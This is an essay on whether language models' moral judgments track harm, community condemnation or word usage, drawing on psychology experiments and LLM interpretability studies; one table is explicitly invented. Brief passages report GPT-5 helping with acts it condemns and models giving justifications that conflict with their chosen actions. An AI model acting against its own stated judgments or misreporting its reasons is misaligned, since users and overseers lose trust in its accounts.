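The best-known argument of this kind comes from Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. As *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) recounts, they distinguish *form*, anything we can observe of language, such as marks or sounds, from *meaning*, a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. A model trained on text receives only form.

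*Externalists* about reference reply that speakers don't need contact with the things they talk about. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that, on this prevailing view, people often refer to things by relying on experts or on a chain of earlier uses. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever extended externalism to AI systems, arguing that philosophers built their theories of reference around human speakers and should remove whatever is peculiar to humans. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply the idea to language models. A model's inputs are only strings of text, but their natural histories connect them to the world, which may be enough for the model's words to refer.

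One of their examples is Lucy, who has never had contact with the mathematician Peano and whose only belief about him is false. She still refers to him when she says "Peano", because she got the name from people who use it for him. If models belong to our linguistic community, their use of "Peano" refers to him too.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) accepts externalism but denies that externalism makes speakers' intentions irrelevant. Lucy can intend to refer to Peano while knowing nothing about him or about how names work. If reference requires that intention, and models can't have intentions of the right kind, then Lucy refers and models don't. This seems a fair reply to the argument from Lucy, but it depends on the claim that models lack such intentions. According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Koch argued in 2025 that model-written text can inherit reference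 from the training data.

None of this obviously applies to "wrong". Koch's argument covers proper names and what he calls paradigm terms. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) counts only nouns as referring. On that account, "was born" has a meaning but doesn't refer, and presumably the same is true of "is wrong". The main problem the paper raises for the view that models only pass on other people's meanings is that a model can apparently use a new name for a new thing. That problem doesn't arise for "wrong", which people were using long before there were models.

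Knowing whether a model's words refer doesn't tell us which of the four hypotheses is true. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* argues that even n-gram models, which choose each word by counting short sequences in their training text, produce meaningful text. If an n-gram model prints "Beating dogs is wrong", perhaps the sentence is about wrongness, but we couldn't use the model to find out whether an unfamiliar act is wrong. And a model whose outputs meant nothing could still print "wrong" for exactly the acts of causing pain for fun. So we can test what a model's verdicts depend on without first deciding whether its words refer.

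### Changing the act, the practice and the standards

In ordinary text, the acts that hurt someone for no good reason are mostly the same acts that people condemn. A model that tracked only pain and motive would therefore agree with one that tracked only condemnation on nearly every familiar case. To distinguish them, we need stories in which people accept an act that hurts someone for no good reason, or condemn one that doesn't.

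Suppose a man on a remote island either beats his dog for fun or brushes it gently, and the islanders either condemn what he does or approve of it. This gives four stories, like the four worlds we used for Genghis Khan. After each story, we ask the model whether the act was wrong by our standards or by the islanders' standards. There are eight combinations, and we would want about a hundred different stories of each type so that the results don't depend on the details of this example.

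All the numbers in the following table are invented. They are the percentages of stories in which an imaginary model answers "wrong".

| What the man does | What the islanders think of it | Wrong by our standards? | Wrong by the islanders' standards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beats the dog for fun | They condemn it | 98 | 97 |
| Beats the dog for fun | They approve of it | 90 | 21 |
| Brushes the dog | They condemn it | 14 | 89 |
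| Brushes the dog | They approve of it | 2 | 5 |

We find the effect of the act by averaging over the islanders' attitudes and subtracting. When judging by our standards, the model calls the beating wrong in (98 + 90) / 2 = 94 per cent of stories and the brushing wrong in (14 + 2) / 2 = 8 per cent, so the act makes a difference of 86 points. We find the effect of the practice by averaging over the acts instead. The model answers "wrong" in (98 + 14) / 2 = 56 per cent of the stories where the islanders condemn the act and in (90 + 2) / 2 = 46 per cent of those where they approve, so the practice makes a difference of only 10 points.

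By the islanders' standards, the effects are reversed. The act makes a difference of 59 − 47 = 12 points, and the practice one of 93 − 13 = 80 points.

The wording of the question has almost no effect on the overall rate of "wrong" answers, which is 51 per cent when the question is about our standards and 53 per cent when it is about the islanders'. But the wording changes the effect of the practice by 70 percentage points, which an experimenter who compared only the overall rates would miss.

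The numbers also show why the experimenter has to specify the standards. Suppose we had asked only "Was it wrong?", and the model had interpreted the question each way half the time. The act would then have made a difference of 49 points and the practice 45. We might have concluded that the model treats wrongness as half cruelty and half unpopularity, when it was answering two different questions.

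### What each hypothesis predicts

The invented model's results fit the hypothesis that it represents both the features and the condemnation. If it represented only the features, the practice would make little difference whichever question we asked. If it represented only what the islanders condemn, the practice would make a large difference even when we asked about our standards.

If the story says "the islanders condemn this", the model can get the islanders' standards right just by copying the word. It would be better to describe the practice through its effects, for instance by saying that the man's neighbours stopped inviting him to dinner when they heard about the dog.

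These stories can't rule out another version of the condemnation hypothesis. The model might track what the people who wrote its training text condemn, and ignore what the islanders condemn unless we ask about it. It would then say that the beating is wrong by our standards whatever the islanders think, just as a model that tracked features would. To separate these possibilities, we could add harmless acts that our own community frowns on, such as wearing pyjamas to a job interview. A model that calls these morally wrong may be tracking our disapproval. This works only for acts that nearly everyone agrees are harmless, because the experimenter has to decide in advance which features could make an act wrong.

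The usage hypothesis needs a separate test, because a model might answer "wrong" just from seeing "beats" and "for fun", without working out what happened. We could tell the model that violet light burns a certain lizard's skin and green light soothes it, and that a man who knows this shines violet light on the lizard for fun. In a second version, green light burns the lizard and violet light soothes it, and the man again chooses violet. The two stories contain the same words, but the man hurts the lizard in only one of them. If the model answers "wrong" equally often for both, it was probably responding to the words rather than to what happened.

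Suppose it doesn't, and calls only the harmful version wrong. Someone could still defend the usage hypothesis by saying that the model's knowledge of usage includes everything a competent speaker would infer from the two stories. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* calls this the inferential side of semantic competence, and contrasts it with the ability to connect words to things, for example by recognizing a chair. A model with perfect inferential competence would pass any text-only test. The usage hypothesis would then be hard to distinguish from the features hypothesis, at least for acts that somebody describes in words. So the lizard stories can refute only the simpler version of the usage hypothesis, on which the model responds to nearby words.

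Companies usually train a model further after it has learned from text, partly on people's ratings of its answers, and this can change how it answers moral questions. To find out what the model learned from text alone, the experimenter has to test the version from before this further training as well.

### What a verdict that survives can't tell us

In the invented results, the model still classifies the beating as wrong by our standards in 90 per cent of the stories where the islanders approve of it. A realist might take this as a sign that the model has learned a moral fact that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks.

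But people who think our customs anchor morality would predict the same result, and so would people who tie wrongness to our actual attitudes, because we changed the islanders' attitudes and left ours the same.

We would have to change the context of anchoring instead, and the obvious way to do this for a text-trained model is to change its training text. Suppose we trained a second model on text in which everybody approves of beating dogs, and it classified beating dogs as morally acceptable. A relativist could say that the model has learned a different moral kind, set up by those people's attitudes, while a realist could say that it has learned a falsehood. A model trained on text in which everybody says that whales are fish would classify whales as fish, and nobody would conclude from this that our opinions anchor the biology of whales.

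We could also ask the first model what would have been wrong if *our* attitudes had been different from the start. But people have written a lot about this question and disagree about the answer. If the model's answer were that cruelty would still have been wrong, this might only show that realists are well represented in its training text. The test is about what the model has learned, so we can't use it to settle what morality is.

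### How people answer similar questions

Psychologists have run a version of this experiment on people since the 1970s. Elliot Turiel wanted to know whether young children distinguish moral rules from conventional ones, or think of all rules as things adults enforce. In his *moral/conventional task*, an experimenter describes a child who breaks a rule, for example by pushing someone off a swing or wearing pyjamas to school. The participant says whether this was wrong and how serious it was. The experimenter then asks whether it would still be wrong if the teacher said there was no rule against it, whether it would be wrong in other places or at other times, and why it is wrong.

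According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, the early results overwhelmingly matched Turiel's predictions. Participants usually said that hitting and stealing would be wrong even without a rule against them, and in other places too, and they cited the harm as the reason. They usually said that chewing gum in class would be fine if an authority allowed it. Most children could make the distinction by age four.

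Some recent results with young children are less clear. Yucel, Brence and Vaish (2026), in *No Fair!*, asked 30 four-year-olds whether acts they had called bad would be okay if their teacher said so. The children still answered "not okay" 70 per cent of the time for acts like hitting and 64 per cent for acts like wearing pyjamas to school, a difference that was not significant. Noyes, Dunham and Keil, in *Subjectivity and Social Constitution*, used similar questions as a warm-up for 90 children aged four to nine. Asked to imagine that everyone had decided hitting was okay, 88 per cent gave the expected answer that it still wouldn't be, but only half gave the expected answer that pyjamas could become okay. Young children seem reluctant to let anyone change a rule, so if a child says that hitting would still be wrong, we can't conclude much until we know what she says about pyjamas. The same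 is true of a model, so our test includes the harmless brushing.

### Harm that depends on permission

The harms in Turiel's task were nearly all playground harms. In *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) asked people about more grown-up cases. In an online survey, 1,635 adults each read one pair of stories and said whether the act in each was OK. In one pair, a teacher spanks a boy who keeps hitting other children. Spanking is illegal and the head teacher has forbidden it in one version, while in the other it is legal and the head teacher has allowed it. The table gives the percentage who said the act was OK in each story, for all six pairs that varied permission.

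| Act | Not forbidden | Forbidden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusing military trainees in a mock interrogation | 58 | 9 | 49 |
| Spanking a pupil | 44 | 5 | 39 |
| Hitting | 52 | 14 | 38 |
| Whipping a sailor | 22 | 6 | 16 |
| Abusing a prisoner | 15 | 1 | 14 |
| Pulling hair | 14 | 4 | 10 |

If we average the six pairs, weighted equally, lifting the prohibition raises the share of participants who find the act OK by about 28 percentage points. That is a large effect for acts that hurt someone, and Turiel's theory doesn't predict it. But on average, about two thirds of participants still said the act was not OK when nobody had forbidden it.

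I doubt that the 28 points measure only the effect of practice, because lifting the prohibition also changes what the person does. A sergeant who abuses trainees after the Pentagon has banned it is disobeying orders, and the trainees may have had no reason to expect it. When the abuse is an official part of the training, he is not disobeying anyone, and the trainees may have known about it when they signed up. Someone who thinks that disobedience and lack of consent make acts worse could therefore change her verdict without thinking that permission itself makes anything right.

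The same problem affects acts that are harmful only because of a custom. The philosopher Shaun Nichols found that people thought it would be wrong for a dinner party guest to spit in their own water glass before drinking from it, even if the hosts allowed it, and he attributed this to disgust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that when Edward Royzman and colleagues repeated the experiment, 71 per cent of their participants thought the spitting had a negative effect on someone. Beliefs about consequences can also explain disagreements between cultures. Hindu participants in one study thought it was very wrong for a son to eat chicken the day after his father's death. This looks harmless to people who don't know that the participants believed it would prevent the salvation of the father's soul.

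So in our island stories, the man should be alone with the dog, nobody should ever find out, and he shouldn't know what his neighbours would think. Then the islanders' approval can't change his motive or anyone's feelings. We should also ask the model whether anyone was hurt, as Jonathan Haidt asked participants in a study of harmless taboo violations, in case it has added consequences that we left out.

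Kelly and colleagues also found that the order of the two stories significantly affected the answers in all but three of their scenarios. Such order effects are easier to avoid with a model, because we can give it each story in a new conversation.

### Changing your mind or just minding less

Critics disputed what the 2007 results showed, and Stich, Fessler and Kelly, in *On the Morality of Harm*, replied to Sousa, Holbrook and Piazza. Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015) ran the most ambitious follow-up, *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*. They read seven stories about serious wrongs, including theft, wife-beating and rape, to 237 adults in places ranging from Californian cities to villages in Fiji and the Amazon. Participants rated each act on a five-point scale from "extremely bad" to "extremely good", then rated it again supposing that an important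 person had said it was not bad, that it happened long ago, or that it happened in a distant society.

In all seven societies, people judged the acts less harshly if they happened long ago or far away. An authority's approval had a significant effect in four of the seven. Piazza and Sousa objected that only a minority had changed their verdict from "wrong" to "not wrong", and that most people hadn't even softened it. *Moral parochialism misunderstood* (Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues, 2016) replies that far more people softened their verdict than hardened it, by more than four to one when an authority approved.

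Both sides can be right, because they measure different things. We should count reversals to find out whether a community's approval can make an act permissible, and look for smaller shifts to find out whether people take any account of approval. Letting the model answer only "wrong" or "not wrong" would miss the smaller shifts, so it is worth asking for a rating as well.

A replication found only small shifts. *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm* (Holbrook, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) reports how people on the streets of Los Angeles and Seoul rated harmful acts on a nine-point scale, where 1 meant extremely bad and 5 meant neither good nor bad. When community leaders said such acts were not bad, the average rating rose from 1.98 to 2.43 among 69 people in Los Angeles and from 2.01 to 2.38 among 52 in Seoul. Both shifts were statistically significant, but participants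 still thought the acts were clearly wrong.

### When an institution loses recognition

A model that passed our test for cruelty might still be wrong about institutions, which we expect to depend much more on people's practices. In *Institutional Actors*, Noyes, Keil and Dunham studied how children learn about institutions. They told 90 children about an island where some people have the job of giving long speeches at ceremonies, which makes two islanders count as best friends. Other islanders have the job of telling jokes that make people laugh. Then everyone on the island decides that different people have these jobs. The children were asked whether a speech by someone who used to have the job would still make two islanders best friends, and whether a joke by someone who used to have that job would still make people laugh.

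The eight- and nine-year-olds said that institutional acts like the speech would no longer work in 77 per cent of their answers, compared with 8 per cent for ordinary acts like the joke. The four- and five-year-olds hardly distinguished the two, at 32 and 28 per cent. The older children understood that making two people count as best friends requires the community to recognize you as someone who can do so, while being funny requires no such recognition.

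The islanders' recognition of the speaker is a ground here, not an anchor. A speech makes two people best friends only if someone with the right job gives it, and the former speaker no longer has that job. The rule about ceremonies hasn't changed. To test whether people treat recognition as an anchor, we would have the islanders forget about best-friend ceremonies, then ask whether the pairs who had already gone through one were still best friends. That is closer to Hawley's question about whether a banknote is still a dollar after everyone has died.

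In *Subjectivity and Social Constitution*, Noyes and colleagues separated two ways in which a category can depend on people, testing 270 children and 360 adults. They asked some participants whether islanders who put turtles and frogs in a single category were "maybe right". They asked others whether someone or something from America that arrived on the island would change category if the islanders decided that it should, for example whether a police officer would become a judge. Participants thought that institutional categories, such as *police officer*, depended more on what a society does than artefact categories, such as *hammer*. But in three of the four studies they were less willing to say that a society could draw the boundaries of institutional categories differently and still be right.

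People can believe that a society's practices make someone a judge and also that his being a judge is not just a matter of opinion. A model that gave both answers would not be contradicting itself, so we shouldn't mark it down.

None of these studies gives us a human score for the island test, because the experimenters didn't ask people to judge the same act by two sets of standards. Holbrook and colleagues came closest by asking at the start for each person's "personal view". When Kelly and colleagues asked whether it was OK for an officer to whip a sailor three hundred years ago, some participants may have answered by the standards of the officer's time and others by their own. To compare the model's answers with people's, we would have to give people the same eight combinations.

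## What experiments on language models show

Nobody seems to have given a language model the island stories, or any other stories that vary the act, the local practice and the standards separately. But several experiments from 2025 and 2026 bear on whether a model's moral verdicts depend on features of acts, on what a community condemns, on both, or only on how people use moral words. The researchers don't discuss grounds and anchors, and might not accept an interpretation in those terms.

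### Why agreement with people can't settle it

Early researchers mostly tested whether a model's moral verdicts match people's. The ETHICS dataset, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021, contains scenarios with moral labels, so researchers can count how often a model's answers match the labels. Delphi's developers trained their model on 1.75 million human moral judgements. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), most of these came from educated people in the United States. A model could agree with most of them by tracking either harm or American disapproval.

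Other researchers looked inside models for a "moral direction". *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* recounts that this direction matched people's ratings of how socially normative various phrases were. This match fits both the features hypothesis and the condemnation hypothesis. *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021), an early paper on the moral direction, describes normativity as conforming to what a society expects, so separating the two hypotheses was not its aim.

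Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and say that evaluations still focus mainly on whether models match human judgements. A high correlation with those judgements can also hide many differences. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that two ChatGPT models' ratings of 60 situations correlated highly with the average ratings of 940 people but differed clearly from them in 52.

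The ways models disagree with people are more informative. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compares models' judgments of 116 short stories with existing judgments from a nationally representative sample of Americans. Most models put more weight than the Americans did on care and fairness, relative to loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each company's larger models differed more from the Americans than its smaller ones did.

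So these models don't simply track what the average American condemns. They might be tracking harm and unfairness, as the features hypothesis suggests. But the people who wrote the training text, or who rated the models' answers, may care more about harm and fairness than the average American does.

### Harmless taboos and changed rules

Nobody seems to have published the obvious behavioural experiment, which is to give language models Turiel's moral/conventional task. In this task, people judge whether an act would still be wrong if an authority allowed it. The experimenter would need new stories, because the models' training text probably includes the famous ones and psychologists' discussions of how people answer them.

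One older test does include an invented local rule. In *When to Make Exceptions* (2022), a camp forbids cannonballing into the pool because the splashes would ruin some art. In one version, a bee is attacking a child, and the expected answer is that breaking the rule is permissible. A model that answers correctly can tell when something else matters more than a rule's purpose. But the camp has the rule with or without the bee, so the test can't show how much the model's verdict depends on the rule's existence. Testing that would require the same splash at a camp that had never forbidden cannonballing.

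The most closely related recent experiment is about taboos. *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* reports tests of GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5 on stories about harmless acts that people strongly condemn. The models condemned these acts too, though slightly less than people do. Their ratings of how bothersome an act was predicted their ratings of how wrong it was, but their ratings of harm did not.

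This favours the condemnation hypothesis, since a model that tracked only harm should not object to a harmless act. However, the experimenters chose the stories because they described harmless acts, so the ratings of harm may have varied too little to predict anything. The models may also have been repeating what they had learned about the experiment, because psychologists have discussed stories like these for decades. Some people would also say that eating a pet is disrespectful, and that disrespect makes an act wrong even when nobody suffers.

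GPT-5 consistently condemned these acts but often helped with them when users asked. So a model's judgment of an act may not reliably predict what the model will do.

Verdicts can also depend on how an experimenter asks for them. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) compares changes to the way a story is told with changes to the procedure, such as whether the model gives its verdict before or after its explanation. Across four models, changes to the procedure flipped the most verdicts. If the islanders' approval made a difference of 10 percentage points to a model's verdicts on the island stories, we would have to repeat the test with other procedures before drawing any conclusion.

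Tuning after pretraining is another possible explanation of what models say about morality. Kasat (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, classified more than 600 responses from 13 models to six classic dilemmas, using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. People at the highest stages appeal to principles they think hold whatever their society's rules are. Most of the responses were at these stages, regardless of model size, though most people reason at a lower one. Some models also gave justifications that conflicted with the action they chose. Kasat suggests that tuning may have taught models to sound like mature moral reasoners. If so, learning to talk that way might be the only reason a tuned model says that cruelty is wrong whatever anyone thinks of it.

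### What a probe can show

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property of a text from a model's internal activity as it processes the text. For example, the probes in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) take 2,048 numbers from this activity, each averaged over a text, multiply each by a weight and add up the results. A high total means the text is probably about a moral matter rather than a neutral one. The weights define a direction in the space of possible internal activity, so researchers often say they have found a direction for morality or truth.

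Finding such a direction shows that the activity contains enough information to predict the property, but not that the model represents it, because the two sets of texts may also differ in other ways. If most of the moral sentences mention a victim and the neutral ones don't, a probe could succeed by detecting mentions of victims. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) warns that probes for truth may also pick up features that only correlate with truth. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds that activity in a model's early layers seems to reflect superficial features of the text.

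A probe also can't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. To test that, researchers have to change the model's internal activity and see whether its answer changes.

### Judging theft and bad manners with the same parts

In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) investigated whether models have separate machinery for moral judgement. They studied 14 fairly small models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, before and after tuning.

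Their test used pairs of phrases that differ by a word or so. One moral pair was "comforting" or "mocking" a crying child at the playground, and one etiquette pair was "greeting" or "avoiding" the host when you arrive at a party. Other pairs were about prudence, taste or evidence, and some were about things other than conduct, such as a harvest. Five annotators who didn't know the intended categories rated the pairs, and the researchers kept the 227 on which the annotators mostly agreed.

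The researchers gave each model a phrase followed by "is" or "is morally", and measured how likely it was to continue with words like "acceptable" or "wrong". They then ran the model on the worse phrase again, but replaced the output of one *attention head* with that head's output from the run on the better phrase. An attention head is a part of the model that carries information from earlier words to later ones. If the replacement moves the model's answer closer to the one it gave for the better phrase, that head helps the model distinguish the two phrases.

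In each model, the ten heads that had seemed especially tied to morality on an earlier set of pairs were just as important for etiquette, prudence, taste and evidence. Their share of the total effect on moral pairs was 1.00 times their share on pairs about other norms when the prompt included "morally", and 0.90 times when it didn't. Removing these heads reduced the models' preference for the better phrase by a fifth to a quarter. It also reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios in the ETHICS dataset by 37 to 39 per cent, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for ten random heads.

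Liga and colleagues also looked at *features*, patterns that a separate algorithm extracts from a model's activity. Some features seemed to respond to moral content, until the researchers swapped the last words of the moral and neutral prompts. The table gives the average activity of 91 such features in one small model.

| Content of the phrase | Ends in "morally" | Ends in a neutral word such as "typically" |
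|---|---|---|
| Moral | 0.150 | 0.007 |
| Neutral | 0.096 | 0.001 |

The features were mostly detecting the word "morally". This supports the usage hypothesis about those features, but not about the models as a whole. When the researchers asked each model to complete a phrase followed by "is a matter of", it favoured the annotators' category 81 to 92 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The models also distinguished phrases that differed only in who might get hurt. For instance, they gave more probability to moral words for driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt than without fastening your own. They did so in 84 per cent of such comparisons.

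However, this information had little effect on the models' verdicts. In seven of eight models, removing the direction associated with moral words reduced the preference for the better phrase in moral pairs by only 2 to 11 per cent. A classifier could identify the standard a pair was about with 83 per cent accuracy from the output of the ten important heads, but it did equally well with ten random heads, so its accuracy could not show which heads mattered to the verdicts.

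The important heads seem to carry information about something like "good or bad", rather than about what people condemn. People disapprove of both mocking children and snubbing hosts, but the heads were also important for pairs about prudence, such as inspecting or forgetting a tent before a camping trip, and hardly anyone would condemn forgetting a tent. When the prompt didn't include "morally", the heads were equally important for phrases in which something good or bad happens to someone. The study can't show whether what the heads carry depends on features of the act or on people's attitudes, because none of the pairs changed what the people around thought.

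### Directions that carry over to new text

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) used larger models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and also compared versions from before and after tuning. To get a direction for each kind of moral concern (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity), they averaged each model's activity over stories about that concern and subtracted its average activity over comparison stories, such as ones about breaches of social convention.

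They then applied the directions to Reddit posts that people had labelled. In all seven untuned models, each of the five directions separated the posts about its concern from the comparison posts, although in the weakest cases it did only slightly better than chance. This shows that the directions transfer somewhat to new wording and that tuning didn't create them, though it strengthened some and weakened others.

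In 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral concern, adding a direction to the model's activity changed its answers to a questionnaire about moral values in the expected way. This is good evidence that the directions can affect what a model says. But amplifying a direction can sometimes change a model's answers even if that direction otherwise hardly affects them, so the result is compatible with Liga and colleagues' finding that information about which standard applies has little effect on verdicts on particular acts.

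Both studies find that models distinguish morality from convention to some extent, which would be surprising if they responded only to nearby moral words. But the models may still not distinguish an act being wrong from people condemning it. People write about cruelty and table manners in very different ways, and a model could learn the moral-conventional distinction from those differences.

We also don't know whether such directions carry over from one culture to another. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), which is about separate internal representations of moral rules and consequences, warns that its findings reflect the social assumptions of the people who labelled the test questions. To test transfer between cultures, we could train a probe on acts that one society condemns and another accepts, and see which of the second society's acts it picks out.

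### "It is wrong" and "people here condemn it"

The best evidence that models represent both features and condemnation would be separate internal states for "this is wrong" and "this society condemns it". No published study seems to have looked for such states, but some recent ones test models on both what people do and what they should do. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) pairs "who is likely to be selected?" with "who should be selected?", and *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) pairs whether it is right to report someone's wrongdoing with whether people do.

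Neither pair includes the question we need, because people often do things that they condemn. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* also treats "Is it right to report?" as a question about an *injunctive norm*, which it describes in terms of socially approved or disapproved behaviour. It therefore equates being right with being approved of, but we want to separate the two.

The missing experiment could use the four island stories about the man and his dog:

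1. Train one probe to predict whether the man hurts the dog, and another to predict whether the islanders condemn him. Half of the beatings are condemned and half are approved, so neither probe can succeed by tracking the other property.
2. Try both probes on different acts and societies, including stories that show condemnation only through its effects.
3. Remove each direction from the model's activity and ask whether the act was wrong by our standards and by the islanders' standards.

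Each story says what the man did and what the islanders thought, so it would not be surprising if both probes succeeded. The last step, removing the directions, therefore matters most. If the model represents condemnation and harm separately, removing the condemnation direction should mostly change its answers about the islanders' standards, and removing the harm direction should mostly change its answers about our own. If removing either direction disrupts both sets of answers equally, the model probably does not represent condemnation and harm separately.

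Even a clear separation wouldn't show whether the model treats the islanders' attitudes as grounds or as anchors. We could test this by describing an act that nobody has reacted to. Suppose the islanders have always condemned anyone who picks blue flowers, and a woman secretly picks a blue flower of a kind that has only just reached the island. If the model's answer is that this was wrong by their standards, it is applying a general condition inferred from their reactions. If its answer is that the act wasn't wrong because nobody condemned it, it is treating condemnation as one of the grounds.

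### Asking in another language

Different communities condemn different things, so another approach is to ask the same question in several languages. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, tested 13 models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. One set of dilemmas included human judgements in each language. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with those judgements, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

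If asking a question in Hindi made a model track what Hindi speakers condemn, we would expect it to agree with them more than this. But the models may understand Hindi less well. Farid and colleagues also studied the explanations given by the model with the best average score. It reasoned mainly about consequences in five of the six languages, but put more weight on duties in Hindi. The similarity across the five languages fits the features hypothesis, but we would also expect it if the model had mostly learned what English-speaking writers condemn and applied that in every language.

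Farid and colleagues compared more than 26,000 responses with training data and found that only about 3 per cent of the text matched word for word. The results are therefore unlikely to come from models reciting passages, but a model could still have learned a philosopher's argument and put it into new words.

Other studies disagree about how much language matters. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) reports that multilingual models adapt their moral answers to the language instead of applying English norms in every language. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) finds that models understate how much moral opinion varies around the world, and that multilingual models are no better than others at capturing the differences found in surveys.

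One experiment suggests that the language used may affect what a model assumes about a story. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compares models' verdicts in nine languages on explicit and ambiguous stories. In ambiguous stories about predatory officials and about betrayal within an organization, the models were much harsher in Danish and Japanese than in Hindi and Bengali. Danish and Japanese are spoken in countries that score better on an index of perceived corruption. In Thai, the models were fairly permissive about ambiguous stories and much stricter about explicit ones.

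This could mean that the models track what each community tolerates, or that they apply the same standard to different assumed facts. Someone who reads that an official asked for money has to guess whether it was a bribe or an ordinary fee, and the better guess may depend on the country. If the models are making such guesses, the result would favour the features hypothesis.

*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) points out that most such studies also don't separate the language of the question from the language in which the model reasons. A better experiment would vary both, along with the community the story is about. If we asked in English about a village in India and in Hindi about a village in England, with all the consequences spelled out, we could tell whether verdicts depend on the language or the community.

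### Models that have read only old text

Researchers can also change the recorded practices by training a model only on old text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text from before 1931. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) used it to study whether talking to such a model changes people's beliefs about how moral the past was. For this study, they collected its answers and GPT-5.5's to 12 moral questions they adapted from opinion surveys.

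The two models gave opposite answers to ten of the questions, on topics such as contraception, abortion and married women's paid work. In Talkie's answers, hitting a child who misbehaves was "justifiable" because it prevents him from doing worse, and interracial marriage was "unsuccessful" because racial differences are "hostile to harmony in marriage".

This seems at first to support the version of the condemnation hypothesis on which models track what the writers of their training text condemned. It counts more clearly against the view that models will reach the same moral verdicts whatever they read. But ten out of twelve overstates how far the models differ on morality in general, because Yakura and colleagues wanted contested topics and drew some of the questions from a list of topics on which public opinion had changed most. They also compared talkie's verdicts with the oldest available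 polls on eight of the topics, and the two agreed on only five. This is a rough check, since the earliest of those polls dates from the mid-1930s and some are much later.

Apart from the difference in training text, GPT-5.5 is larger, and its developers have tuned it extensively. In 94 of 300 trials its answer didn't take a side, so the researchers had to make it choose.

Talkie's reasons are claims about consequences, which suggests another explanation. Talkie could have learned from old books that such marriages are unhappy. It might then share GPT-5.5's view that happiness matters but be mistaken about what makes people happy. The Hindu participants' verdict on eating chicken raised the same problem.

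*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) gives a clearer example of usage, from models trained from scratch on Polish text from before 1918. Given the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", a small model continued with a hostile stereotype about a Jewish tavern-keeper. A larger one imitated a demographic report and made up contradictory figures. These models had learned how newspapers of the time continued such a phrase, but a single sample can't show how they would judge an act.

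A model trained on old text may also need tuning before it can answer questions, and this tuning can introduce modern attitudes. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model tuned on answers taken directly from historical documents to address this problem. Making a modern model imitate the past isn't enough. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) reports that a tuned modern model's imitations fooled an automated judge but not human readers.

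A much better comparison is already possible. The collection page for talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* includes a modern model with the same architecture and the same amount of training computation. Neither base model has been tuned, so researchers could compare how the two complete the same sentences. Yakura and colleagues recommend using a matched modern model in future work, but nobody seems to have published a comparison of these two models' moral verdicts.

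Suppose we gave both twins stories about hitting a child who misbehaves. Some stories would leave out the consequences, and in others the child would be hurt and behave no better afterwards. We could also describe what the people in the stories think and ask about their standards.

| Possible result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The twins disagree only when the story leaves the consequences open | They respond to the same features but have learned different things about what hitting does to children |
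| They still disagree when the story states the consequences | They have learned different conditions for being wrong, or different habits of using the word |
| They disagree by their own standards but agree about the standards of the people in the story | They can distinguish a local practice from the verdict they would give themselves |
| Each gives its own verdict whatever the people in the story think, even when asked about their standards | They have picked up the attitudes of the people who wrote their training text, without being able to apply anyone else's |

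If the twins had learned different conditions, it would probably be because people in 1930 condemned different things. But neither twin would need to represent what anyone condemned, just as the child who learned from her grandmother what is unkosher didn't need to know about rabbis.
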